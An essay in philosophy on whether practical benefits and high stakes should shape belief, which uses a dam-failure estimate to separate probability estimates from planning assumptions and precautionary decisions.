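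Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, suggests finding out what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. He imagines an agnostic who is persuaded by Pascal's wager, tries to believe by living among believers, and eventually succeeds. Then a despot who persecutes believers takes power. Belief is now a bad bet, but she doesn't stop believing when she notices this, so her belief never rested on the bet. If the despot had taken power while she was still trying to believe, she would have stopped trying, so her efforts did rest on it.

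The same test works on estimates. If the inspectors lowered their figure just because draining had become more expensive, they must have based their estimate partly on the price.

Kelly allows benefits a good deal of indirect influence on belief. A parent kept awake by worry can telephone the child, and will probably end up with both the comforting belief and evidence for it. Someone paid to believe that the office lights are on can go and switch them on. A person could even make a policy of investigating only the questions whose current answers are unwelcome, and each resulting belief might fit the evidence perfectly. This policy should worry anyone who commissions inspections. An owner who orders new inspections until one is reassuring, and then stops, may be reasonable at every step, but someone who read only the final report would be badly misled.

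Kelly does not claim to have proved his case. He thinks it moves the burden of argument to the pragmatists.

### The case for counting benefits

*Equal treatment for belief* (Rinard, 2018) gives a strongly pragmatist answer, proposing that whatever principles determine what a person should do also determine what they should believe. If the right act is the one with the highest expected value, the right belief is the one with the highest expected value too. Evidence would still matter much as it does now, because true beliefs help people get to the shops and buy the right insurance. In a few cases, though, the benefits of a belief would make it right to hold even though the evidence doesn't support it. One of Rinard's examples is a person in terrible chronic pain who gets relief only from acupuncture, and only while believing, against the evidence, that it unblocks a flow of energy. An evidentialist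 has to say that this person should not believe it.

Evidentialists such as Shah and Kelly can soften this by distinguishing reasons to bring about a belief from reasons to hold it. Someone might have every reason to take a pill that produced the belief, but no reason to believe it. Shah says that if the dispute were about which beliefs to bring about, pragmatists would win easily. Rinard objects that nobody could follow the resulting advice, which is to take the pill but avoid the belief.

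Other evidentialists say only that the person should *try* to believe, which avoids the contradiction. Rinard answers with a story about workers trapped in two mines. A billionaire will rescue the workers in each mine only if their captain believes that the number of stars is even, and neither captain has any evidence about it. Both captains try to believe it. Captain Merriweather succeeds and saves hundreds of lives, but Captain Bellwether fails and hundreds die. If each captain should have tried but should not have believed, then Bellwether did everything right and Merriweather did something wrong, which seems backwards.

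The story is hard to dismiss, but it may prove less than it seems to. An evidentialist can admire what Merriweather did for his miners while noting that he has no idea how many stars there are. Bellwether tried just as hard and was unlucky, and an evidentialist can call his belief about the stars rational without calling him a hero. Rinard's complaint still holds in one respect, since a captain who asks for advice gets two conflicting answers. Lee, in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, argues that evidentialists can face a real dilemma of this sort even if they are right that there are no practical reasons for belief.

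Pragmatists have also tried to answer Kelly and Shah directly by arguing that people can believe for practical reasons. Some point out that people often cause their own beliefs for practical reasons, by choosing their company or their reading. Schmidt (2021), in *On believing indirectly for practical reasons*, finds a limit to this strategy. Choosing one's company is an action, so the benefit may be a reason only for the action. To claim that it is also a reason for the belief, a pragmatist has to assume that reasons for being in a state of mind are more than reasons to get into it.

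McCormick (2019), in *Can Beliefs be Based on Practical Reasons?*, argues for a more direct link. A parent whose child is under general anaesthetic might believe that the child will wake up because the statistics are good, or because the belief gives the parent peace of mind and the strength to look after the other children. On many accounts, McCormick says, a belief is based on a reason if the person treats that reason as justifying it, which they can do without noticing. An employer may treat the fact that a candidate is male as a reason to think him better qualified, yet sincerely deny doing so. If people can unknowingly base beliefs on bad evidence, it seems they can base them on benefits in the same way.

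This probably shows that Kelly's account of belief is too simple. But such beliefs survive best when nobody examines them, which does little to recommend them. McCormick thinks some beliefs held for practical reasons are rational and some held for evidential reasons are not.

McCormick (2015) explains transparency differently, proposing that people attend to truth because true beliefs serve nearly all their other goals. One of the responses to McCormick's book that Aikin introduces in *Believing Against the Evidence* is by the philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who imagines offering someone a billion pounds to believe that she is seven feet tall. Anyone looking at her would fail to believe it, and it can't be because they care more about her height than about the money. Sullivan-Bissett suspects that practical stakes affect how much evidence people require, without being reasons for belief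 themselves. Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, treats the effect of stakes on evidence requirements as a separate debate.

Pragmatists disagree about whether evidence is itself a reason for belief, apart from any practical benefit. Leary, in *Epistemic Reasons for Action*, describes a puzzle for those who think there are both practical and evidential reasons for belief. If there are also both kinds of reason for action, it is strange that evidential reasons matter so much for what people should believe and so little for what they should do. If there are only practical reasons for action, these pragmatists have to explain why belief is different, which is what pragmatists usually demand of evidentialists.

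Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, raises a related problem about how practical and evidential reasons would combine, especially when the reasons balance. Someone with equally good reasons to take either of two roads may take either, but someone with equally good evidence for and against a claim ought to suspend judgement rather than pick an answer. Suppose the evidence about a dam is exactly balanced, and a sponsor offers $10 for believing it sound and $10 for believing it unsound. It is hard to say what the prizes change, or what an extra dollar on one side would do. Berker concludes that there are no practical reasons for belief.

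Rinard avoids the problem by recognizing only one kind of reason. In *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), Rinard holds that evidence for a claim is not in itself a reason to believe it. This is hard to accept, because it implies that water seeping from the foot of a dam is a reason to believe the dam is weak only to the extent that true beliefs about dams are useful. Rinard, once an evidentialist, also doubts that either side has an argument that should persuade the other.

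The dispute continues, though some philosophers think it rests on a misunderstanding. Bradley (2023), in *Reasons for Belief in Context*, argues that the disagreement disappears once each side makes its context clear. Nolfi (2026), in *Explaining the Normative Significance of Epistemic Evaluation*, starts from the ordinary conviction that what a person should believe, all things considered, depends partly on how well the belief meets standards such as fitting the evidence. Nolfi argues that familiar versions of two popular explanations don't fully support this conviction, and develops another explanation.

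None of these pragmatists thinks that the benefit of believing a claim makes it more likely to be true. A pragmatist might hold that the people living below the dam ought to be certain that it will fail, and still offer odds of 19 to 1 that it will stand. So even if pragmatism is right, other people can't use a belief held for its benefits as information about the hazard. An inspector who adopted beliefs for their benefits would need separate beliefs, based on evidence, to report.

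### Beliefs that help make themselves true

Sometimes the benefit and the evidence are harder to separate. James described a climber in the Alps who can escape a bad position only by a dangerous leap. Confidence will steady the climber's legs, which would shake from doubt.

Suppose that climbers who give themselves a 20% chance of making a leap hesitate and succeed 20% of the time, while those who give themselves a 90% chance succeed 90% of the time. Both credences are accurate for the climbers who hold them. Before a climber has settled on either, the evidence about earlier leaps doesn't favor one over the other, but the benefits of success favor the higher one. A climber who works up the confidence then has good evidence of success, which includes the confidence itself. Even a strict evidentialist may have little to object to, except perhaps while the climber is still working up that confidence.

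Illness is usually a less clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of belief discusses a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive are more likely to do so, and suggests that knowing this might itself be evidence that the patient will survive. It would be, but perhaps not enough to justify certainty. If firm belief raised the chance of survival from 20% to 40%, a patient who was sure of surviving would still probably be wrong. The accurate credence would be 40%, and any confidence above that would be held for its benefits in the ordinary, disputed sense. John Stuart Mill thought that hope needs much less support than belief, and a patient who could get the same benefit from hoping would face no conflict between benefit and accuracy.

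Believing in a hazard can also help make it real. If all of a bank's depositors believe that it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The withdrawals do the damage, so a customer who thinks the bank is sound but withdraws to be safe does as much harm as one who is convinced it will fail. Acting as if a hazard is real can therefore help to create it. For hazards like this, planners need to distinguish the chance that the bank would fail if everyone stayed calm from the chance that it will fail given how people are behaving. They don't need this distinction for a dam, because its strength doesn't depend on what people believe about it.

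### Accepting without believing

Most people who prepare for unlikely hazards don't need to believe that the hazards will happen. Kelly denies that benefits can justify a belief, but thinks they can justify a *supposition*. If a disaster is unlikely but only extensive preparation would save people from it, they may reasonably decide to suppose, when making their plans, that it will happen.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the classic account of this attitude, which he called acceptance, in 1992. In one example, a person planning a building project has a range of cost estimates from subcontractors, which add up to between, say, $800,000 and $1 million. To decide whether to do all the work at once, the planner takes it for granted that the total will be at the top of the range. If a friend offered a prize for the closest guess at the final cost, the planner would name a lower figure from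 the same estimates, because the purpose would be different.

L. Jonathan Cohen drew a similar distinction in a book published the same year. For him, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance is a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept in court that a client is innocent while privately feeling sure of the client's guilt. Both accounts make acceptance voluntary, whereas belief normally forms by itself in response to evidence. Acceptance can also be limited to a context. The lawyer need not treat the client as innocent outside court, but it would be very odd to believe only on certain days that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. Belief also comes in degrees, whereas a plan either uses a premise or does not.

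This last difference explains why organisations need planning assumptions. The calculation of whether to drain the reservoir uses the 5% chance directly, so nobody has to accept that the dam will fail. But an evacuation plan has to specify how deep the water will be and how long people have to leave, which requires a definite scenario. So the emergency planners accept that the dam will collapse suddenly, while the town's finance office accepts for its annual budget that the dam will stand. The two offices don't contradict each other, because these are planning assumptions and not beliefs.

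Rinard has a fair objection to replacing belief with acceptance everywhere. The person with chronic pain gets relief only from really believing the theory of energy flows, so merely accepting it would do nothing. The objection mostly fails for hazards, because the benefits come from precautions such as draining reservoirs and keeping generators working, and acceptance is enough for people to take those precautions.

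Acceptance can't replace the estimate, however. The French philosopher Pascal Engel argued in 1998 that acceptance is different from belief but rests on it. Bratman's example of the builder makes this plausible. The builder needs beliefs about the range of likely costs to pick the top of it. If nobody believed anything about the likely cost, $1 million would be no more sensible a premise than $10 million. The lawyer, likewise, needs to know what the evidence suggests to defend the client well.

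Whether someone can plan on a claim for years without coming to believe it is partly a psychological question. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter proposes that a person who accepts something against their own belief has to notice when the belief is about to guide them, block its usual effects, and reason from the accepted claim instead. The belief remains, just as a feeling remains when someone keeps a straight face at bad news. Accepting therefore takes repeated effort, and someone who is tired or busy will tend to slip back into relying on what they believe.

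Soter thinks this is manageable for a lunch date with an unpunctual friend, since one need only turn up on time and make no other plans. It is much harder for a parent who has decided to accept a child's word about something serious, because the doubt will come up in so many parts of their life together. Soter's evidence comes from experiments on controlling emotions, which found that suppressing one's reactions is tiring and that people who do it habitually tend to have worse mood and poorer mental performance. It is plausible but unproven that these findings carry over to beliefs, since Soter's argument relies on the similarity between controlling emotions and controlling beliefs.

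If Soter is right, long-term planning can go wrong in two ways. Staff who think a national blackout very unlikely may let the generator tests lapse, because they go back to acting on their ordinary belief whenever they stop making an effort. Or they may come to believe that the blackout will happen. Soter notes that people who accept something for a long time will probably look for different evidence and weigh it differently, and so may change their beliefs without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same danger for people who practise a religion on hope alone, because imitating believers for long enough tends to turn a person into one. Pascal advised his listener to become a believer this way, but the effect is a problem for anyone who wants to plan for a hazard without changing their estimate of how likely it is.

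Planners have some advantages over Soter's parent. They can write the assumption down and follow it during working hours without monitoring their own thoughts. Many precautions also take very little effort. People insure their houses for decades without coming to expect a fire, perhaps because paying a bill once a year gives them little reason to imagine one. Someone who runs monthly evacuation drills and works beside maps of the flooded town will find it harder not to expect a flood.

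Bratman's example suggests a way to test whether planning on a figure changes a builder's belief about the cost. A researcher could ask the builder for a best guess on the first day, and again after a year of working to the top figure with no new information about prices. The builder could consistently plan on $1 million and bet on $900,000 throughout, but we would have to test builders to learn how many would keep the same guess.

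## Should high stakes change what is believed?

A builder can plan on one figure and bet on another only if the estimate behind the bet is independent of the plan. Some philosophers of science doubt that estimates can be independent in this way. They argue that scientists have to decide when their evidence is good enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. If they are right, the inspectors' 5% may already reflect a judgement about the people living below the dam.

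### Rudner's argument

Rudner's (1953) *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* gives the best-known version of the argument. It begins from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so accepting one requires deciding that it is probable enough. The probability required depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Judging how serious a mistake would be is partly an ethical matter, so Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work.

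Rudner's most striking example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Before the first explosion, its physicists had to be satisfied that they would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wanted to know what probability of safety they had required, why they had not required a higher one, and whether anyone had thought of the question in those terms.

Rudner argued that even a perfect scientist would have to decide how much evidence is enough. He knew that scientists' values affect which problems they study and that their feelings sometimes distort their results, but he thought these facts proved little, since a perfect scientist could keep personal feelings out of the laboratory. He wanted scientists to decide openly how much evidence to require, because otherwise they would do so by habit or without noticing.

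### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should say how probable they are on the evidence and let the people who use the hypotheses decide what to do.

Acting on a claim doesn't require treating it as certain, as Jeffrey's example of skating on a frozen lake shows. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and that, compared with staying on the bank, an afternoon's skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad. Skating then has the higher expected value, so the skater should try the ice. As Jeffrey says, nobody can fall in only part way, so the skater has to commit fully to the act while only 80% confident that the ice will hold.

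His main argument concerns a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose tests make it 99.9% probable that the batch contains no live virus. Whether that is enough to accept the hypothesis depends on what the vaccine is for, such as inoculating children or pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify this.

Suppose throwing the batch away costs $100,000, and a contaminated batch does $1 billion of harm if children receive it and $1 million if monkeys do. By the cost-loss rule, a doctor should throw the batch away if the chance of contamination is above 1 in 10,000, and a vet should do so if it is above 1 in 10. If the actual chance is 1 in 1,000, the doctor should throw the batch away and the vet should use it. A scientist who declares the batch clean will mislead the doctor, and one who declares it contaminated will mislead the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone gives the wrong answer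 to those with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, both the doctor and the vet can use it to make the right decision.

The problem is worse for general scientific laws, because people rely on them in many kinds of decisions. The harm from being wrong about the laws of electricity, for example, depends on the decision being made.

Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who observed that choosing an action is not the same as accepting a hypothesis, even when the action is exactly what we would choose if we knew the hypothesis to be true. Jeffrey treats faith in a similar way. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates urges Meno to look for knowledge even though he can't be sure that anyone can find it. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking, looking is worthwhile even at a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Jeffrey thinks that "faith" in such cases, including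 Pascal's, means commitment to a line of action that would be useless or harmful if the claim were false.

He admitted that his view had serious problems. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and textbooks on electricity state the laws without attaching probabilities to them. He wrote that these problems might be fatal to his account but would not save Rudner's.

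### Levi on deciding what to believe

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that Jeffrey had given up too much, since scientists do seem to settle questions and move on. Levi distinguished deciding how to act from deciding what to believe, and argued that only the first requires judgements about harm. On his view, a scientist who wants only the truth has no preference about which answer is correct, treats all errors as equally serious, and suspends judgement when the evidence is insufficient.

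Such a scientist still has to choose how cautious to be, but can do so for scientific reasons. In 2012, physicists announced a new particle, later identified as the Higgs boson, only after their results were so strong that chance alone would produce them about once in 3.5 million tries if the particle did not exist. They waited to guard against flaws in their models and the flukes that turn up when researchers search in many places at once. No lives were at stake, but a false discovery would have wasted years of later research.

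Levi's distinction explains how a chemist can believe that a drug is safe and still refuse to sell it, but it is less helpful to a drug regulator. Even while the regulator suspends judgement, the drug is either on sale or not, so the regulator needs to know how likely it is to be dangerous, and belief in Levi's sense does not include that probability.

### Choices inside a probability

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.95 is accepting a different hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities.

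Heather Douglas, the philosopher who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, thinks this answer leads to an endless regress, because a scientist who doesn't accept the first probability must assign a probability to it, then another to that one, and so on. But an inspector can be 5% confident that a dam will fail without first accepting a statement about her own confidence, just as she can feel cold without first concluding that she is cold. If somebody asks how reliable the 5% is, she can describe the tests behind it, and the questions will usually end after a few steps.

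Someone estimating a hazard has to decide when to stop testing and record an estimate. High stakes are a good reason to test for longer, but further tests could raise or lower the estimate. The stakes can therefore affect how much work goes into an estimate without pushing it in a particular direction.

Douglas's stronger argument is that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a final figure. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause liver cancer in rats. Pathologists decide which slides of liver tissue show cancer, and some slides are borderline. Suppose 14 of 100 exposed rats clearly have cancer and 12 more are borderline, while 11 of 100 unexposed rats clearly have cancer and 3 more are borderline. Counting the borderline cases gives 26 against 14, which looks alarming. Leaving them out gives 14 against 11, which could easily be chance.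 A pathologist who worries about public health might count the borderline cases, while one who worries about the cost of regulation might leave them out.

One remedy is to publish both counts, or to estimate how likely each borderline slide is to show cancer and carry that uncertainty through to the final result. Either would let readers see what difference the choice makes. This works less well for bigger choices, such as whether to assume that very small doses are harmless. Researchers can give some weight to each assumption, but they have to pick the weights, and they can't list every assumption they might have made. Scientists can therefore approach Jeffrey's ideal but not fully reach it. That doesn't justify adding a pessimistic margin on purpose, which the Bureau of Reclamation tries to avoid in its estimates.

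Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) tests Rudner's claim on Rudner's perfect scientist, who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and cares most about advancing science. Dressel imagines this scientist deciding whether to use a model. If H is the harm avoided by not using a bad model and B is the benefit of using a good one, then using the model is worthwhile when the probability that it is good exceeds H/(H + B). For example, if H is 9 and B is 1, the scientist needs to be more than 90% sure that the model is good.

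Dressel concludes that scientists can in principle avoid judgements about harm outside science, because they could count only harms and benefits to science. But if two models are equally good for science and one would lead to better decisions about public health, Dressel thinks that even a perfect scientist should choose that one rather than toss a coin. Such ties may be fairly common, since scientists can often say only that a probability lies between, say, 0.3 and 0.4.

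Dressel doesn't think the perfect scientist should go further. Douglas had suggested that values are harmless as long as they only determine how much evidence is enough. But if H were 999,999 and B were 1, the scientist would need to be 99.9999% sure. No realistic evidence would provide that certainty, so the scientist would reject the model whatever the evidence showed. Refusing to use it might still be right, but Dressel says scientists should then present the refusal as an ethical decision, not a scientific finding.

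Values also affect which probability scientists estimate. What a climate model should count as an "impact" depends on what people want to protect, and a dam's owner has to decide whether a flooded car park counts as a failure. Dressel points out that once people have settled the definition, estimating the probability doesn't require any further value judgement.

### The two bank cases

Philosophers who study knowledge have raised a similar question with everyday examples. The best known is Keith DeRose's. On a Friday afternoon, he and his wife drive to the bank to deposit their pay and see long queues. He suggests coming back the next day, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago and it was open until noon. His wife says that many banks close on Saturdays. Nothing much depends on whether the bank is open, and he replies that he knows it will be.

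In the other version, they have just written a large cheque that will bounce, with serious consequences, unless their pay is in the account before Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours and asks whether he *knows* this one will be open. He is as confident as before, but he says that he doesn't, and that he had better go in and check.

Many people find both replies reasonable. One explanation is *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that what is at stake for a person affects how much evidence they need in order to know something or be justified in believing it. The cheque isn't evidence about the bank's opening hours. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, therefore treats the view as a middle way between the evidentialists and pragmatists of the previous section. Only evidence supports the belief, but practical concerns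 determine how much of it is enough. (DeRose himself used the cases to support a different theory, on which the standard for the word "know" changes with the situation in which people use it.)

The cost-loss rule explains what he does without any change in belief. Suppose he is 95% confident both times that the bank will be open, and queuing costs him $10 worth of time. Finding the bank closed would cost him $40 in the first case and $2,000 in the second. Queuing is worthwhile if the chance that the bank will be closed is above 25% in the first case and above 0.5% in the second. The chance is 5%, so he should go home in the first case and queue in the second.

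The rule doesn't explain why "I know it'll be open" sounds wrong in the second case. It may sound wrong because saying you know something usually tells the listener they can stop checking. Juzaszek discusses two other explanations from philosophers who think stakes don't affect the standard of evidence. Georgi Gardiner holds that a person has to rule out more possibilities when more is at stake, including unlikely ones such as a recent change of hours. Jaakko Hirvelä thinks evidence determines what we are permitted to believe, but we may have practical or moral reasons to suspend judgement anyway. Juzaszek replies that Gardiner's view depends indirectly on moral concerns, since they often determine which possibilities matter.

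Pragmatic encroachment also has the strange consequence that DeRose stops knowing the bank will be open if the couple remember the cheque on the way home. He has learned nothing about the bank, and his credence is still 95%.

Encroachment has fairly sensible implications for the dam. With $100 million at stake, inspectors who are 95% confident that the dam will hold shouldn't say they know it will. This doesn't entitle them to say that it will fail, and their estimate of the chance of failure stays at 5%. But some philosophers think that high stakes can also lower the amount of evidence a belief needs. Juzaszek's example is someone who reports sexual violence. The argument is that being wrongly disbelieved can do so much harm that others should initially believe the report even without further evidence. If the same applied to hazards, weak evidence might justify believing in a danger that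 was terrible enough.

### Precaution as a rule for belief

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to withhold protection against serious harm. The chapter *The precaution controversy* quotes two influential versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment, says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and campaigners, calls for precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos as an example of the harm such rules are meant to prevent. By the time scientists had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to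 prevent severe damage.

Both versions are about measures, so they are naturally read as instructions to governments. The philosopher Martin Peterson rejects this reading. *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson, 2007) is one of several works in which he argues that the principle fails as a rule for action. He had earlier published a proof that it conflicts with other basic principles of rational choice in decisions that could lead to deaths. Roughly, a strict precautionary rule always favors the option less likely to kill, however small the difference, whereas rational choice allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a tiny increase in risk. A strict rule would require the spillway rebuild that the Bureau of Reclamation ruled out.

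Peterson's alternative, in *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), treats precaution as advice about what to believe. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, describes the proposal's three parts: decision makers should prefer false alarms to missed dangers, consider the views of all experts and not only the most prominent, and recognise that more is not always better.

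Sweden's decisions about the painkiller metamizole, also called dipyrone, show what the proposal would mean for a regulator. The drug can cause agranulocytosis, a sudden and sometimes fatal loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Sweden took it off the market in 1975, later allowed it again, and withdrew it for good in 1999, according to Prescrire International's *Sagas* (2025).

Estimates of the risk differ greatly. The German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief compares an international study from 1986, which found about 1.1 extra cases per million users per week, with a Swedish study that found about one case for every 1,439 prescriptions. An average prescription would have to last about 12 years for these figures to agree. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers chose to count, since the 1986 study included only patients who already had symptoms. Douglas's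 pathologists faced the same kind of choice.

A regulator who followed Peterson's first principle would lean towards believing that the drug is dangerous, since a false alarm is better than a missed danger. But the regulator could ban the drug without believing this. Suppose the regulator gives the Swedish figure a 30% chance of being about right. If other painkillers work nearly as well, a ban does little harm, and 30% is easily enough to justify it. Losing the drug might do much more harm to patients with severe cancer pain, and the bulletin suggests that doctors keep it for such uses. The same probability can support both policies, whereas a firm belief that the drug is dangerous, adopted to justify the ban, would mislead the cancer specialists, who are in the position of Jeffrey's vet.

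The European Commission and Sweden's drug regulator might agree about the risk of metamizole and disagree about how much its benefits are worth. So the Commission's decision in late 2024 to keep the drug on the market doesn't show that it thinks the drug is safer than the Swedish regulator does.

Peterson turns his second principle into rules about belief. A decision maker must believe a claim if every expert believes it, may believe it if at least some do, and must not believe it if none do. Elkin objects that when experts disagree, these rules let decision makers choose whichever side they like and ignore the other, which the principle was supposed to prevent. Peterson had avoided probabilities because he feared that combining experts' opinions would produce a falsely precise figure. Elkin agrees that this can happen. If one expert thinks a treatment is 30% likely to work and an equally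 reliable expert thinks it is 90% likely, the average of 60% hides their disagreement, but a decision maker can keep both figures instead of averaging them.

Keeping both estimates is often enough to make a decision. If the experts had instead given 30% and 90% as the probability that a drug was dangerous, and a ban was worthwhile at any probability above 10%, both estimates would justify the ban. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if the threshold lay between 30% and 90%. The decision maker would then need another rule, and Elkin mentions one much like minimax. That is a cautious rule for action, so some precaution has to enter at the decision stage anyway.

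Peterson's proof may not rule out precaution as a rule for choosing actions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* argues that some of the proof's premises should be rejected, and that precaution can again be such a rule. Even if the proof holds, applying the principle to beliefs instead doesn't seem to solve the problem. A regulator who believes in dangers too readily and acts on those beliefs will still take too many precautions, and the reason will be harder to see.

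### Two puzzles about the standard of evidence

The philosopher J. Adam Carter and Peterson later raised two puzzles about how strong the evidence of a threat must be before precaution is justified. They restate the puzzles in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, in reply to a critic.

One puzzle is whether the required strength of evidence depends on the severity of the harm. If it doesn't, a nuclear meltdown that would kill ten people and one that would kill ten billion need equally good evidence, which is absurd. If it does, someone has to decide whose view of severity counts. A company that wants to build a road in Alaska and an agency worried about the local salmon will disagree about how bad it would be to lose the salmon.

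Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, answers that weighing these interests is already part of any political decision about costs and benefits, and that once this is done, no further problem remains about the standard of evidence. Carter and Peterson reply that the problem they raise is with stating the principle at all. They say that giving all interests equal weight would often produce about the same average severity whatever the actual damage, because developers and environmentalists take such fixed positions.

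That seems unlikely in the reactor case that set up the puzzle, since even the keenest developer would think ten billion deaths worse than ten. The cost-loss rule also handles this case. If cancelling the reactor would be as bad as one death, the rule recommends cancelling when the probability of an accident is above 1 in 10 for the smaller accident, or 1 in 10 billion for the larger. In the road case, the company and the agency can agree about the probability that the salmon will die out and argue openly about what the salmon are worth. They don't have to settle that argument before estimating the probability.

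The other puzzle concerns risks so small that regulators should ignore them. Suppose scientists estimate that a substance has a one in a million chance of causing cancer, but are only 50% sure that their estimate is correct. Multiplying these gives one in two million, so being less sure of the estimate makes the risk look smaller, which is plainly the wrong way round. Carter and Peterson note that one could instead multiply the probability that the substance is *safe* by 50%, so that doubt makes it look less safe, but they think it arbitrary to choose this calculation just because it gives the answer we want.

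Steglich-Petersen says that asking how likely a substance is to be safe isn't arbitrary, because many versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce it. Carter and Peterson object that a burden of proof determines who has to provide the information, not how to combine the numbers.

They are right about that, but neither calculation is correct. Multiplying the estimated risk by 50% assumes that the substance is harmless if the estimate is wrong. Multiplying the estimated probability of safety by 50% assumes that the substance certainly causes cancer if the estimate is wrong, which gives a risk of just over 50%. The correct method is to ask how dangerous the substance would probably be if the estimate were wrong. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is half of one in a million plus half of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 2,000.

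Steglich-Petersen comes close to this with the example of a man in Baltimore who reads that there is an 80% chance of thunderstorms, then realises he may have been reading the forecast for Chicago. His doubt alone doesn't make a storm in Baltimore more or less likely. Carter and Peterson reply that risks that attract public debate are different, because most of them turn out not to be negligible. If so, that is evidence about what to expect when an estimate is wrong, and it belongs in the calculation. The burden of proof can then settle separate questions, such as who pays for the tests and whether the substance stays off the market until they are finished.

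### Political stakes and an institution's beliefs

Juzaszek defends the most direct version of precaution as a rule for belief. Laws are supposed to rest on scientific evidence, but the precautionary principle lets governments act before the evidence is complete. He reconciles the two by arguing that political stakes affect how much evidence an institution needs to believe something. The institution still bases its beliefs only on evidence, but needs less of it when missing a danger would be terrible.

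Juzaszek's main example is the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", in Britain in the 1990s. Ministers had to decide whether to believe that the cattle disease was linked to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people, and whether to slaughter millions of cattle or ban beef exports. Juzaszek builds on a proposal by the philosopher Stephen John, who argues that policymakers should demand more evidence for a claim when wrongly acting on it would do serious harm, and less when wrongly failing to act would.

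John's proposal is about when policymakers should *accept* a claim, which need not involve believing it. As a rule for acceptance, it is close to the cost-loss rule and makes good sense. Juzaszek applies it to belief, which creates a problem. Keeping a few risky organs out of food costs little, while slaughtering millions of cattle costs a great deal, so the evidence might be strong enough for the first measure and too weak for the second. If the standard of belief depends on the cost of acting, ministers would have to believe in the link when discussing organs and not believe in it when discussing slaughter.

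Lowering the standard far enough can also justify contradictory beliefs. Suppose the county with the pumps thinks the flood is 70% likely to come down the north valley and 30% likely to come down the south. If the stakes lower the standard to 20%, the county would be justified in believing that each valley will flood, though it knows only one will. It can still *prepare* both valleys without contradiction. A standard of 2% would justify believing that the dam will fail when it is 95% likely to stand. Juzaszek could avoid these results by keeping the standard at 50% or higher, but then his principle wouldn't cover most of the hazards that precautions are for.

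He gives two reasons for caring about what institutions believe as well as what they do. One is that some beliefs, such as racist ones, may be wrong to hold even if nobody acts on them, but this has little to do with whether beef is dangerous. The other is that a law based on an unjustified belief is hard to justify. This is a fair point, and it favours basing the law on a belief that the evidence already supports. A minister can be fully justified in believing there is a 10% chance that beef is killing people, and can cite that risk as the reason for a ban.

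This approach is hardest to apply when an official has to give a yes-or-no answer about a fact. Juzaszek describes a border agency deciding whether to believe that someone has fled persecution. He says the harm of sending a genuine refugee back might lower the standard of evidence, while worries about border security or public opinion might raise it. The officer has to grant or refuse the whole claim, but a legislature can weigh those concerns in advance and set the probability at which officers must treat a claim as true. If that threshold is 40% or lower, an officer who thinks a story is only 40% likely to be true could grant asylum and still record 40% in the file.

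## Why the estimate still matters after the decision is made

The inspectors' 5% estimate still matters after the dam's owner starts draining the reservoir, because other people have decisions to make about the same dam and the owner will have to decide again next year. The estimate might seem unnecessary to the owner, since the reservoir would be draining even if the inspectors had said 10% or 50%. The 40% in the asylum officer's file can also seem unnecessary once the officer has said yes.

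### One estimate, many decisions

Suppose a firm has a factory below the dam. Moving would cost $12 million and a flood would cost the firm $40 million, so its action threshold is 30%. At 5%, staying has an expected cost of $2 million, and the firm should stay. (That is with the reservoir full. Once the water is down, there is even less reason to move.)

Now suppose the firm never sees the 5% estimate, only the emergency plan, in which the owner tells staff to assume that the dam will fail. That is a sensible premise for an evacuation plan, but a firm that believed it would spend $12 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million.

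A campsite on the river bank is in a different position. Closing for the month that draining takes would cost it $10,000, and a flood would do $20 million of harm to the people in the tents, so closing is worthwhile if the chance of a flood that month is above 0.05%. A 5% chance over a year is roughly 0.4% in a month, so the campsite should close. An insurer covering the factory for the year would need to charge about $2 million plus its own costs. If it believed the emergency plan's assumption that the dam will fail, it would charge more than $40 million. That assumption gives the campsite the right answer by luck but misleads the factory and the insurer, whereas all three can use the 5% estimate.

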